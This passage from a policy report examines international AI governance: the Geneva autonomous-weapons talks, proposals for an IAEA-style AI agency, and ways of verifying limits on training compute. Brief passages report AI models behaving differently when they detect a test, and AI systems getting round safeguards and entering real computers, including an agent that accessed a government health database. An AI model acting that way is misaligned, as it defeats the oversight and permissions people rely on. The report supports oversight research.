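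Since 2024 the experts have worked from a "rolling text" that the Dutch chair keeps updating. Its five parts cover what counts as an autonomous weapon, how the laws of war apply, what to prohibit or regulate, other ways to ensure compliance, and who is accountable. Many of the arguments are about single words. Most states wanted to drop "lethal" from the description of the weapons, because machines that only wound people or destroy property might not be covered if it stayed. The United States, Russia, China and Israel insisted on keeping it. Most states accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they disagreed about its legal weight. Austria and Pakistan thought the laws of war already implicitly require such control, while the United States regarded it as useful guidance. Israel and India asked whether it would apply at every stage, from design to use.

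These disputes partly reflect how much freedom each government wants for its own weapons. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and Russia says existing law is enough. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to six, with seven abstentions, to call on states to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The United States, Russia and Israel voted against the resolution, and China abstained. A year earlier the United States had voted for a similar resolution and Israel had abstained.

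On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reported wider support in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) more cautiously describes the same 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

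### The November 2026 conference

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do after the experts' mandate ended. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the central sentence weakened over the week. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account relies on unnamed delegates.

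| When | Proposal on the table |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
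| Final text, Saturday morning | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States did not soften its position either, despite the understanding on military AI that Bessent had reported after the Shenzhen meeting. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft a text. States will decide whether it should be binding only after the experts have finished, and that decision will again need consensus.

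The new mandate is a small step beyond that of 2024 to 2026, because the experts are now supposed to draft an instrument rather than only formulate "a set of elements" of one. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. António Guterres had wanted those negotiations to begin in 2026. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

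### Why only Strasbourg produced a treaty

Agreement was easier in Strasbourg because the Council of Europe invited states that shared its values and had expelled Russia in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are held under a convention whose members include the main military powers and many of the states that fear those powers' weapons.

The voting rules also differ. The Council of Europe's ministers can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and the United States and the other non-members took part in the negotiations only as observers. No single government could have stopped the convention, and any that disliked it could stay out. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so one objection can block a treaty. Even if all 98 states on the campaign's list were parties to the weapons convention and fully supported a treaty, Russia could still have blocked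 it.

The rule also gives a determined opponent influence long before the final decision, because supporters make concessions to try to win its consent. In November they dropped the terms "protocol", then "prohibitions and restrictions", then "negotiate", and got no promise of a treaty in return.

How much governments would have to give up probably mattered more than procedure. A government with decent human rights laws can join the Council of Europe's convention and change very little. A ban on some autonomous weapons would take away equipment that armies are developing and that some have reportedly already used. The negotiators in Strasbourg also left out defence, which is the hardest subject and the only one the Geneva talks cover.

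Supporters of a weapons treaty could move the talks to the General Assembly, which decides by vote, or negotiate outside the UN, as governments did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and Israel could stay out, and the treaty would then not legally restrict their weapons. But the consensus talks do not restrain those weapons either, and Bruun and her colleagues found that states had been cautious in other forums while they waited for the experts in Geneva. Extending the talks to 2028 may prolong that caution for another two years.

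### Are broad, shallow treaties worth having?

CADE noted that critics of the Council of Europe's convention say it mainly reaffirms existing practice. The explanatory report largely supports this criticism. Such a treaty can also do some harm if governments cite it as proof that international law already covers AI, when the treaty hardly addresses the most dangerous uses.

The committee that prepared the ground for the convention chose a broad framework because it thought that detailed duties would be premature, that more states would accept general ones, and that rigid rules might hold back innovation. Defenders of this approach can cite the treaties protecting the ozone layer. In 1985 governments signed a framework convention that required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which made cuts mandatory.

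The weapons convention is a reason not to rely on that example. It is also a framework designed to take new protocols, yet states have failed for more than a decade to agree on one for autonomous weapons. A framework makes it easier to add rules that governments already want, and the discovery of the ozone hole in the 1980s helped to create that demand. The 21 signatures to the Council of Europe convention are also weaker evidence that shallow treaties attract members than they first appear, because no state had ratified it two years after it opened for signature.

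Amending the Council of Europe's convention would be difficult because every party has to accept a change before it takes effect. However, the preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, so willing states could negotiate a separate protocol. They could begin with the convention's vague duty to exchange information about risks found in research, and specify which incidents a government must report and how quickly. States would give up far less by agreeing to this than by accepting a cap on AI capability, and the duty would apply to models that companies have not yet released.

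## An international agency for AI on the model of the IAEA

In 2023 company executives, researchers and the UN Secretary-General took up the idea of an agency for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors count, weigh and film nuclear material in most of the world's countries. The Council of Europe's AI convention has no inspectors, so its parties will have to rely on each other's reports. Whether an agency for AI could work depends on how the IAEA's inspectors work and on the political bargain under which countries admit them.

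### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its delegate Bernard Baruch offered the UN a plan for giving them up. An international authority would control the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear work. If a state broke the rules, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would destroy its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up the veto, and the plan was never adopted.

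Zaidi and Dafoe studied this episode in 2021 for its lessons about AI. According to Hatz, they saw the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which great powers, shocked by the bomb, seriously discussed ideas that would normally look naive. Support then declined because of Cold War hostility, fears for national sovereignty, domestic politics and excessive secrecy. Zaidi and Dafoe thought secrecy could do similar harm to AI policy, since it makes organisations deliberate badly and gives rivals less reason to trust each other. They also warned against relying too heavily on a single case.

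Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz also reviewed, concluded that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. The suspicion was reasonable, because Soviet scientists would have had to stop before learning how to build a bomb, while the Americans would have kept that knowledge even after destroying their bombs. China would have the same complaint about a freeze on AI that began while American laboratories were ahead.

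The IAEA, founded in 1957, was much less ambitious. Its tasks were to promote the civilian use of nuclear energy and to check that its help was not used for military purposes, and it did not take over any mines or reactors. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, greatly expanded the inspectors' work. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Boudreaux and colleagues argued that this bargain became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

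The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear powers to accept inspections, though all five have volunteered some civilian plants. An AI treaty that copied this arrangement would require inspections in countries such as Chile and Norway but not in the United States and China, where most frontier training takes place. The US and Chinese governments might prefer this, but it would do little about loss of control, which is most likely to begin in the leading laboratories. To be useful, an AI agency would need more access to the leading powers' facilities than the IAEA has ever had to the nuclear powers' weapons work.

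### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards begin with a declaration. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the inventory listing that each nuclear facility must provide. It gives the type, quantity, form and location of all nuclear material, and any changes since the last list. The agency then checks whether the figures add up:

*opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for*

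If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If the closing measurement shows 104 kg, one kilogram is unaccounted for. Small gaps usually come from measurement error, but in a large plant that error can hide a large loss. A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within one percent has an uncertainty of 80 kg.

Inspectors therefore check the books and also seal containers and install cameras in storage areas to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. When they return, they check the seals and the footage, count the items, weigh some of them and take samples for analysis.

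How often IAEA inspectors return depends partly on a unit called the significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material with which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It also depends on the agency's estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make weapon parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
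|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | Within one month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | Within one month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg | One to three months | Within three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three months to a year | Within one year |

A store holding 8 kg of separated plutonium therefore needs a check about once a month. Inspectors can come less often if the plutonium is still inside spent fuel, because a state would first have to extract it chemically. For uranium the unit counts only the isotope uranium-235, and 25 kg of it is contained in about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. In June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium at that level, or a little over ten significant quantities, and governments could agree on that number even when they disagreed completely about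 Iran's intentions.

These measures do not detect plants that a state has not declared. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which requires states that adopt it to also declare such things as uranium mines and centrifuge factories. Inspectors can visit with as little as 24 hours' notice and swab surfaces for traces of secret nuclear work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require states to adopt the protocol, but more than 140 have brought it into force.

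About once a year, analysts compare what the state has reported with what the inspectors found and with other information, such as satellite images and trade records. Krawec considers this cross-checking the feature that makes the system work. If the evidence points to a violation, the agency's board of 35 states can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot punish anyone itself, as Wasil (2024) stressed in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*

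### Three proposals for AI

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in a short post, *Governance of superintelligence*, that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for efforts to build superintelligence. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would come under an international authority, which could inspect AI systems, test them for compliance with safety standards, restrict their release and require audits. Companies could start by voluntarily following some of the rules the authority would be likely to set. The authority would deal with existential risk and leave individual countries to decide questions such as what a chatbot may say.

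Robert Trager and colleagues published a different design that August, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions instead of companies, checking whether a country's laws and regulators met an agreed minimum standard. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Trager and colleagues modelled the organization on the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering. The scheme excluded military AI.

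If an American company trained a powerful model without the required tests, the agency in the OpenAI proposal might discover this by auditing the company. Under Trager's proposal, the organisation would check whether American law required the tests and whether anyone enforced it. If not, the United States would lose its certificate, and other members would have to stop buying American AI. Governments would find Trager's scheme easier to accept because it avoids sending foreign inspectors into private laboratories. But members would lose a great deal by shutting out the country whose companies supply much of the world's best AI, and might look for reasons to renew its certificate.

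Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, thought the 2023 proposals for an "IAEA for AI" lacked substance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) tried to add it by proposing four linked institutions. National regulators would require developers to give notice of frontier training, protect their models from theft, report large data centres and share test results. An International AI Agency would turn these rules into common standards, monitor whether countries and companies followed them, and help poorer countries get access to AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would be the counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, allowing advanced chips to go only to countries whose rules the agency had certified. The fourth institution would be a joint AI project of the United States and its allies.

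Belfield proposed building the agency in five phases, and about half of the plan has been realised. In the first two phases, AI safety institutes would test frontier models and then develop their network, and they have done both. In the third, governments would use the AI summits to agree on risk thresholds, but the Paris summit dropped the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. The fourth phase is monitoring, and independent researchers already do the simplest part of it by comparing companies' safety frameworks with the promises those companies made. Nobody has started on the fifth phase, trial inspections of data centres under an international agency.

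The Secure Chips Agreement has the same weakness as the Baruch Plan. It would build on American export controls, which the Chinese-led World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) treats as part of a "zero-sum game mindset" that leaves less room for cooperation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty attracted members because a state that gave up the bomb could buy reactors. A chip agreement would need to make China a similar offer, and the United States would have to honour it by selling China advanced chips as long as China followed the rules. Washington has loosened its controls at times, for instance by letting Nvidia sell some AI chips to China again in 2025, and it tightened them in November 2026. It did not tie these changes to China's safety rules, so China has little reason to expect more chips in return for complying.

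### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister and Finland's president took up the idea of a new institution in an appeal, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

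Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries signed at the start: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. By the next day 21 countries had signed, but the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India had not, according to Stanciuc. The signatories have at most a tenth of the AI computing capacity that the UN's scientific panel counted, but they include the Netherlands, where the chip-machine maker ASML is based.

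The wording commits the signatories to little. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors, or only publishing test methods for others to use. An institution that convened states would not thereby have the power to stop a model. It would also need criteria for when to convene them, and governments have not agreed on any capability thresholds. The signatories have agreed to explore an institution, which is still only a proposal.

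Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman asked for common standards and fast incident reporting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed verification systems and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes the reply of the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) reports that President Trump had attacked AI oversight the same week.

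China does not object to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). That falls far short of agreeing to let inspectors into Chinese data centres, and nobody will test China's position as long as the United States refuses such oversight. The IAEA, by contrast, had both the United States and the Soviet Union as members from the beginning.

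Several of the governments behind the September call signed the Paris Call in November, which lists the September call among the efforts it builds on. The Paris signatories agreed to comply with safety standards under the oversight of "competent national authorities", according to the text from the Prime Minister of Canada. This arrangement is closer to Trager's design than to the IAEA's, but it has no body to certify the national authorities.

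### Which of the inspectors' tools transfer

Krawec examined the IAEA's tools one by one, without addressing whether to found an agency. She listed 24 and looked for an equivalent of each in AI development or computing. She then judged how hard each equivalent would be to build, whether it needed several countries, who would want it and how soon it could start. She worked through three in detail.

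The IAEA's database of public information is the easiest of its tools to adapt for AI. Software collects news, government documents, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility, and analysts correct the tags. A similar database for AI could gather model releases, patents, company disclosures and shipping records for chips. Krawec rated this highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Such information can lead to inspections, as it did after Iranian whistleblowers revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme.

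Voluntary reporting ranked in the middle. Some states tell the IAEA more than they have to, for instance about exports of uranium ore concentrate, or report monthly instead of yearly. AI companies already publish reports on their models and could add incidents, known misuse and the full results of attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. They might do this to prevent stricter laws, but they can also stop whenever the news is bad, as several have done with their safety pledges.

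Krawec gave a low rating to the inventory listing, the basis of nuclear accounting. For AI it would be a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, including the chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. The list would not be especially difficult to make, but no international body has the authority to demand it.

The ratings measure how soon a tool could be in use, and the tools that could start soonest would give the least assurance. Voluntary reports and a database of public information both omit whatever a company chooses not to disclose. A verified list of chips would make both more useful, because analysts could compare a company's account of its training with the hardware it owns. Before a world agency exists, a country could require such lists from the data centres on its own territory, as Belfield's first institution would, and decide later whether to share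 them.

### Is AI too different from uranium?

The most common objection is that AI is software, so inspectors would have nothing physical to examine. Belfield replied that training is a very physical process. He thought a frontier training run in 2030 might use tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. Such a site would be hard to hide. AI chip suppliers are also easier to monitor than nuclear suppliers. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the controlled goods used in nuclear work has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

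This reply works for training but not for the models it produces. If someone steals a kilogram of plutonium, the store's accounts will eventually show the loss. Someone who steals a model copies a file and leaves the original in place, so even a perfect inventory of the data centre would not reveal the theft. Companies also publish the weights of some models for anyone to download, which has no nuclear parallel.

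AI has no stable equivalent of the significant quantity either. Physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, and the IAEA has used a figure of 8 kg for decades. The best substitute for AI is a compute threshold. But if the computation needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years, as the estimates cited by Ho and colleagues suggest, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 will take 10^24 in 2030. An AI agency could lower the threshold a hundredfold and inspect many more developers, or keep it high and let the capability spread unchecked. Belfield expected thresholds to rise so that they would cover only the largest models. He also acknowledged that his institutions would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training distributed across many sites, removed the need for huge data centres.

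Some AI models act differently when they detect a test, a difficulty nuclear inspectors have never had when weighing plutonium. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what it oversees, and that even full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this problem. An agency could therefore be much surer of how much computing power a laboratory had used than of whether the resulting model was safe.

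Critics also point out that private companies lead in AI, while governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. This objection seems weaker. Private firms own many nuclear power plants, and inspectors visit them because the state has accepted safeguards and requires its companies to cooperate. Belfield thought that international rules for frontier AI could concentrate on five to ten companies, far fewer than the operators the IAEA deals with. Companies have more reason to fear losing trade secrets, because an inspector who learned how a laboratory trains its models could save a competitor years of work. The IAEA keeps states' declarations confidential, but an AI agency would probably need inspection methods that reveal less to the inspectors.

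Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do, but AI has had no comparable disaster. Belfield hoped that government tests would produce agreement about the dangers. Real incidents now provide better evidence than tests. The leaders who signed the September call cited AI systems that had got around safeguards and broken into real computers, and Australia's prime minister disclosed that week that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The United States had most of this evidence and still rejected global oversight. More proof of danger might change its position, but part of the disagreement is about who should have authority over American companies.

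### Did the IAEA itself succeed?

Some critics say the IAEA is a poor model because it failed in the cases that mattered most. Before 1991 its inspectors visited the sites that Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in undeclared buildings at a research centre they had been visiting.

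Samples that IAEA inspectors took in North Korea in 1992 showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused them access to two suspicious sites, and the IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council in 1993. The government later expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Wasil used Iran to show how much the IAEA depends on powerful states. Its inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, the Security Council backed sanctions, and these led to negotiations. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew two years later, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was complying. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran then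 suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

In Iraq the agency did not look beyond what the government had declared, and the Additional Protocol was largely a response to that failure. By March 2003 its inspectors had reported finding no sign of a revived nuclear programme there. They were right, but the United States invaded anyway. In North Korea and Iran the agency detected the violations, but other governments could not agree on a response or did not keep their agreements. Wasil concluded that inspectors provide valuable information but cannot replace the major powers' will to act on it. He also thought an AI agreement would be worthwhile even if it lasted only a few decades, because researchers could use the time to learn how to control advanced systems.

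Rules on AI would be harder to enforce than nuclear rules were against Iran. An AI agency that caught an American or Chinese laboratory breaking the rules would have to refer the case to the UN Security Council, where that laboratory's government has a veto, the same veto that Baruch failed to remove in 1946. Russia blocked stronger measures there to protect its ally Syria after the chemical weapons watchdog found in 2021 that Syria had broken its obligations, and the United States and China would have their own companies to protect. Members could get around the veto by agreeing in advance on penalties that need no Council vote, such as the loss of chip supplies or of access to members' markets.

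## Checking compliance with a limit on AI training

Other countries must show that a country has broken an AI agreement before they can penalise it. If the agreement limits training, one state must be able to confirm that another has trained no model beyond the agreed amount of compute. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, he did not know and asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?", according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. In July 2026, researchers at the leading AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", Fortune (2026) reported. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

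The check also has to protect secrets, or no government would admit a rival's inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore aims only to show that certain chips are not part of a large training run, while revealing as little as possible about what they are being used for instead.

Cryptography may help check compliance without exposing private data. In the approach Lawfare describes, one party runs an agreed program on its data and shows the other only the result. The other party can confirm that the right program ran on the right data. For example, the program might add up the operations in a company's training log and report only whether the total is under the limit.

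That would prove that the training recorded in the log complies with the limit, but the company might have left a training run out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checks on the computing a country declares from the search for undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres.

### Why inspectors would count chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for controlling computing power instead of data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect. Suppliers can refuse to sell the chips. The number of operations used in training can be measured, and is a rough guide to what a model can do.

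The supply of chips depends on the chipmaker TSMC, the machine maker ASML and three producers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. In the worst case, governments could halt production, because there are so few plants to close. Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only technical feasibility, not whether the governments and companies concerned would agree.

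Existing rules on training compute rely on developers' own figures. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities and so poses systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check such figures.

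### What each method shows, and how ready it is

Ansari rated 20 hardware methods on a four-point scale of readiness. A "currently deployable" method exists as a product or a working prototype. A "near-term" method needs engineering but no fundamental research. A method that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" method is only a concept. For whistleblowing, which is not a hardware method, the table uses the judgement of Baker and colleagues.

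| Method | What it can show | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records and chip registries | Who owns the chips and where they should be | Analysis of trade data is deployable; registries are near-term |
| Satellite images and power monitoring | Where large data centres are | Deployable for coarse detection |
| On-site inspection | Whether the hardware matches the declaration | Deployable |
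| Records of training runs | Whether a declared run happened as claimed | Requires R&D |
| Devices on or beside chips | How much the chips compute, or what kind of work they do | Mostly requires R&D |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know about a violation | Ready to implement |

The deployable hardware methods can find chips but reveal little about what the chips compute. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups methods by the cooperation they need: those a state can use alone, such as satellites, those that need the suspected country's permission, and those that need special rules for hardware.

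**Sales records and registries.** Koopmanschap and Barten used data from Epoch AI, which had traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify many of these owners, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. In a separate survey, which covered only large data centres, Epoch AI located just 15 percent of the chips.

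A registry would give each chip an identity and track it from factory to disposal. Software could also check roughly where a chip is, by having a server at a known place send it a coded challenge and time the response. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

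The main weakness of registries is that they miss chips that companies bought before the registry began or that smugglers diverted. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American prosecutors broke it up.

Satellite images can reveal a large AI data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that level. Smaller sites can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel. Electricity records have a similar limit, because many factories and ordinary data centres also draw a lot of power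 all day. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if a state hid its chips, outsiders could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them, though hiding the larger number would be difficult.

On-site inspectors can count chips, compare them with a registry and confirm that idle machines are switched off. They need no new technology, but like nuclear inspectors, they need the host's permission. They cannot tell by looking at a server whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions, and they cannot be at every site all the time.

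During training, a developer can save copies of the model's weights at intervals and record which data it used between them. An inspector picks two consecutive copies, repeats the computation from the earlier one and checks that the result matches the later one. The developer also hands over a hash of each record as the run proceeds, so that an inspector can detect later changes. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal its contents.

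Repeating a whole frontier run would cost too much, so *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes checking random samples on machines cut off from any network. If 1 percent of the segments were false and inspectors checked 300 at random, their chance of picking at least one false segment would be:

*1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent*

That calculation assumes that the test recognises any false segment it checks, and Ansari notes that nobody has yet proved the existing schemes secure. A perfect record of one run also gives no information about a run that the developer never declared.

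**Devices on chips.** Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, not to withstand tampering. Some chips can also certify which program they are running, although the versions Ansari reviewed could not do this across the many chips that a frontier training run needs. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop proper built-in controls, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

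Each government would also have to trust the chip's designer. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied installing any. Some proposals would let an outside authority switch chips off remotely, and Ansari expects many states to reject that much foreign leverage. Ansari thinks a device used only for metering doesn't have to be unbreakable if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as it does with the IAEA's seals.

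Engineers could add monitoring devices, separate from the AI chips, to existing data centres, and both sides could examine the devices before they are installed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record a cluster's network traffic for later checks. The device would not detect chips that the operator had failed to declare.

Other devices would measure the electricity that chips draw. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and collected 23.4 hours of recordings. Software that had learned only from permitted work detected all 188 sessions of training hidden within such work, typically in about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

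The result is promising, but the models in Kimpson's test were tiny compared with frontier models, and the method fails if the recordings of permitted work are incomplete or falsified. At the same error rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the signals. Recognising training is also easier than measuring how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on how much computing could be hidden.

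**Whistleblowers.** A frontier training run involves many engineers, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and say they have ample precedent, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A small project needs fewer people, and a government determined to cheat can choose them carefully. The UN (2025) briefly warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight, and lists whistleblower protection among the ways to verify claims about frontier AI.

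Baker and colleagues hope to make up for the weakness of single methods by combining six largely independent layers of verification, including national intelligence work. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, a violator would escape all six once in 64 attempts on average. In practice the layers' failures would overlap, since a government that hides a building from satellites will probably also vet the people who work there.

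### Six years or a few?

Ansari estimates that the most demanding hardware methods are at least six to eight years away, including the time for development and deployment. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic, saying that checks on AI work in data centres could be possible "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort.

The two estimates partly describe different equipment. Ansari's timetable is for functions built into new chips, which then have to replace the old ones. The Oxford plan would install separate monitoring hardware in data centres and build a shared, mutually checked facility to analyse the results, so it could start with chips already in use. If speed matters, separate hardware is the better choice, though built-in meters might eventually be more precise.

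Ansari also thinks governments have limited time to use their hold over chip production. That hold could weaken by about 2032, or by 2036 on a more optimistic estimate, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and training spreads over more sites. If controls built into chips are not ready until 2034, suppliers might no longer be able to insist on them.

### How a fixed limit wears away

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations. One chip delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice. A run at the limit then needs:

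*10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours*

With 100,000 chips, this takes about 700 hours, or 29 days. The site would draw around 100 megawatts, enough for satellites to detect it easily.

Algorithms improve, however, so developers need less computing each year to reach the same capability. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that the amount needed falls about sixfold a year. The table applies that rate to the run above, with the same kind of chip and 29 days of training.

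| Years after the treaty | Operations for the same capability | Chips needed for 29 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 100,000 | 100 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 16,700 | 17 MW |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2,800 | 2.8 MW |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 460 | 0.5 MW |

After two years, the developer needs one thirty-sixth of the original computing. The run is legal under the treaty because it stays far below 10^26 operations. If the parties lowered the limit to keep up, they would have to look for sites of 2,800 chips. After about 15 months, the number of chips needed would already have fallen below 10,000, the smallest site that satellites reliably detect. Assuming a price of roughly $30,000 per chip, the smuggling network Gomes describes moved about 5,000 chips, nearly twice as many as this run would need.

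These figures depend heavily on the rate of improvement. At the slower rate cited in 2023, a tenfold saving every two years, the same run would still need 10,000 chips after two years, giving inspectors more time. Faster chips would reduce the number further at either rate.

A limit of 10^26 would already miss some of the most capable models. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute were typically too high, so outsiders cannot reliably work out the figure without a developer's records. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so controlling chips could slow a developer even where a limit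 on each training run did not.

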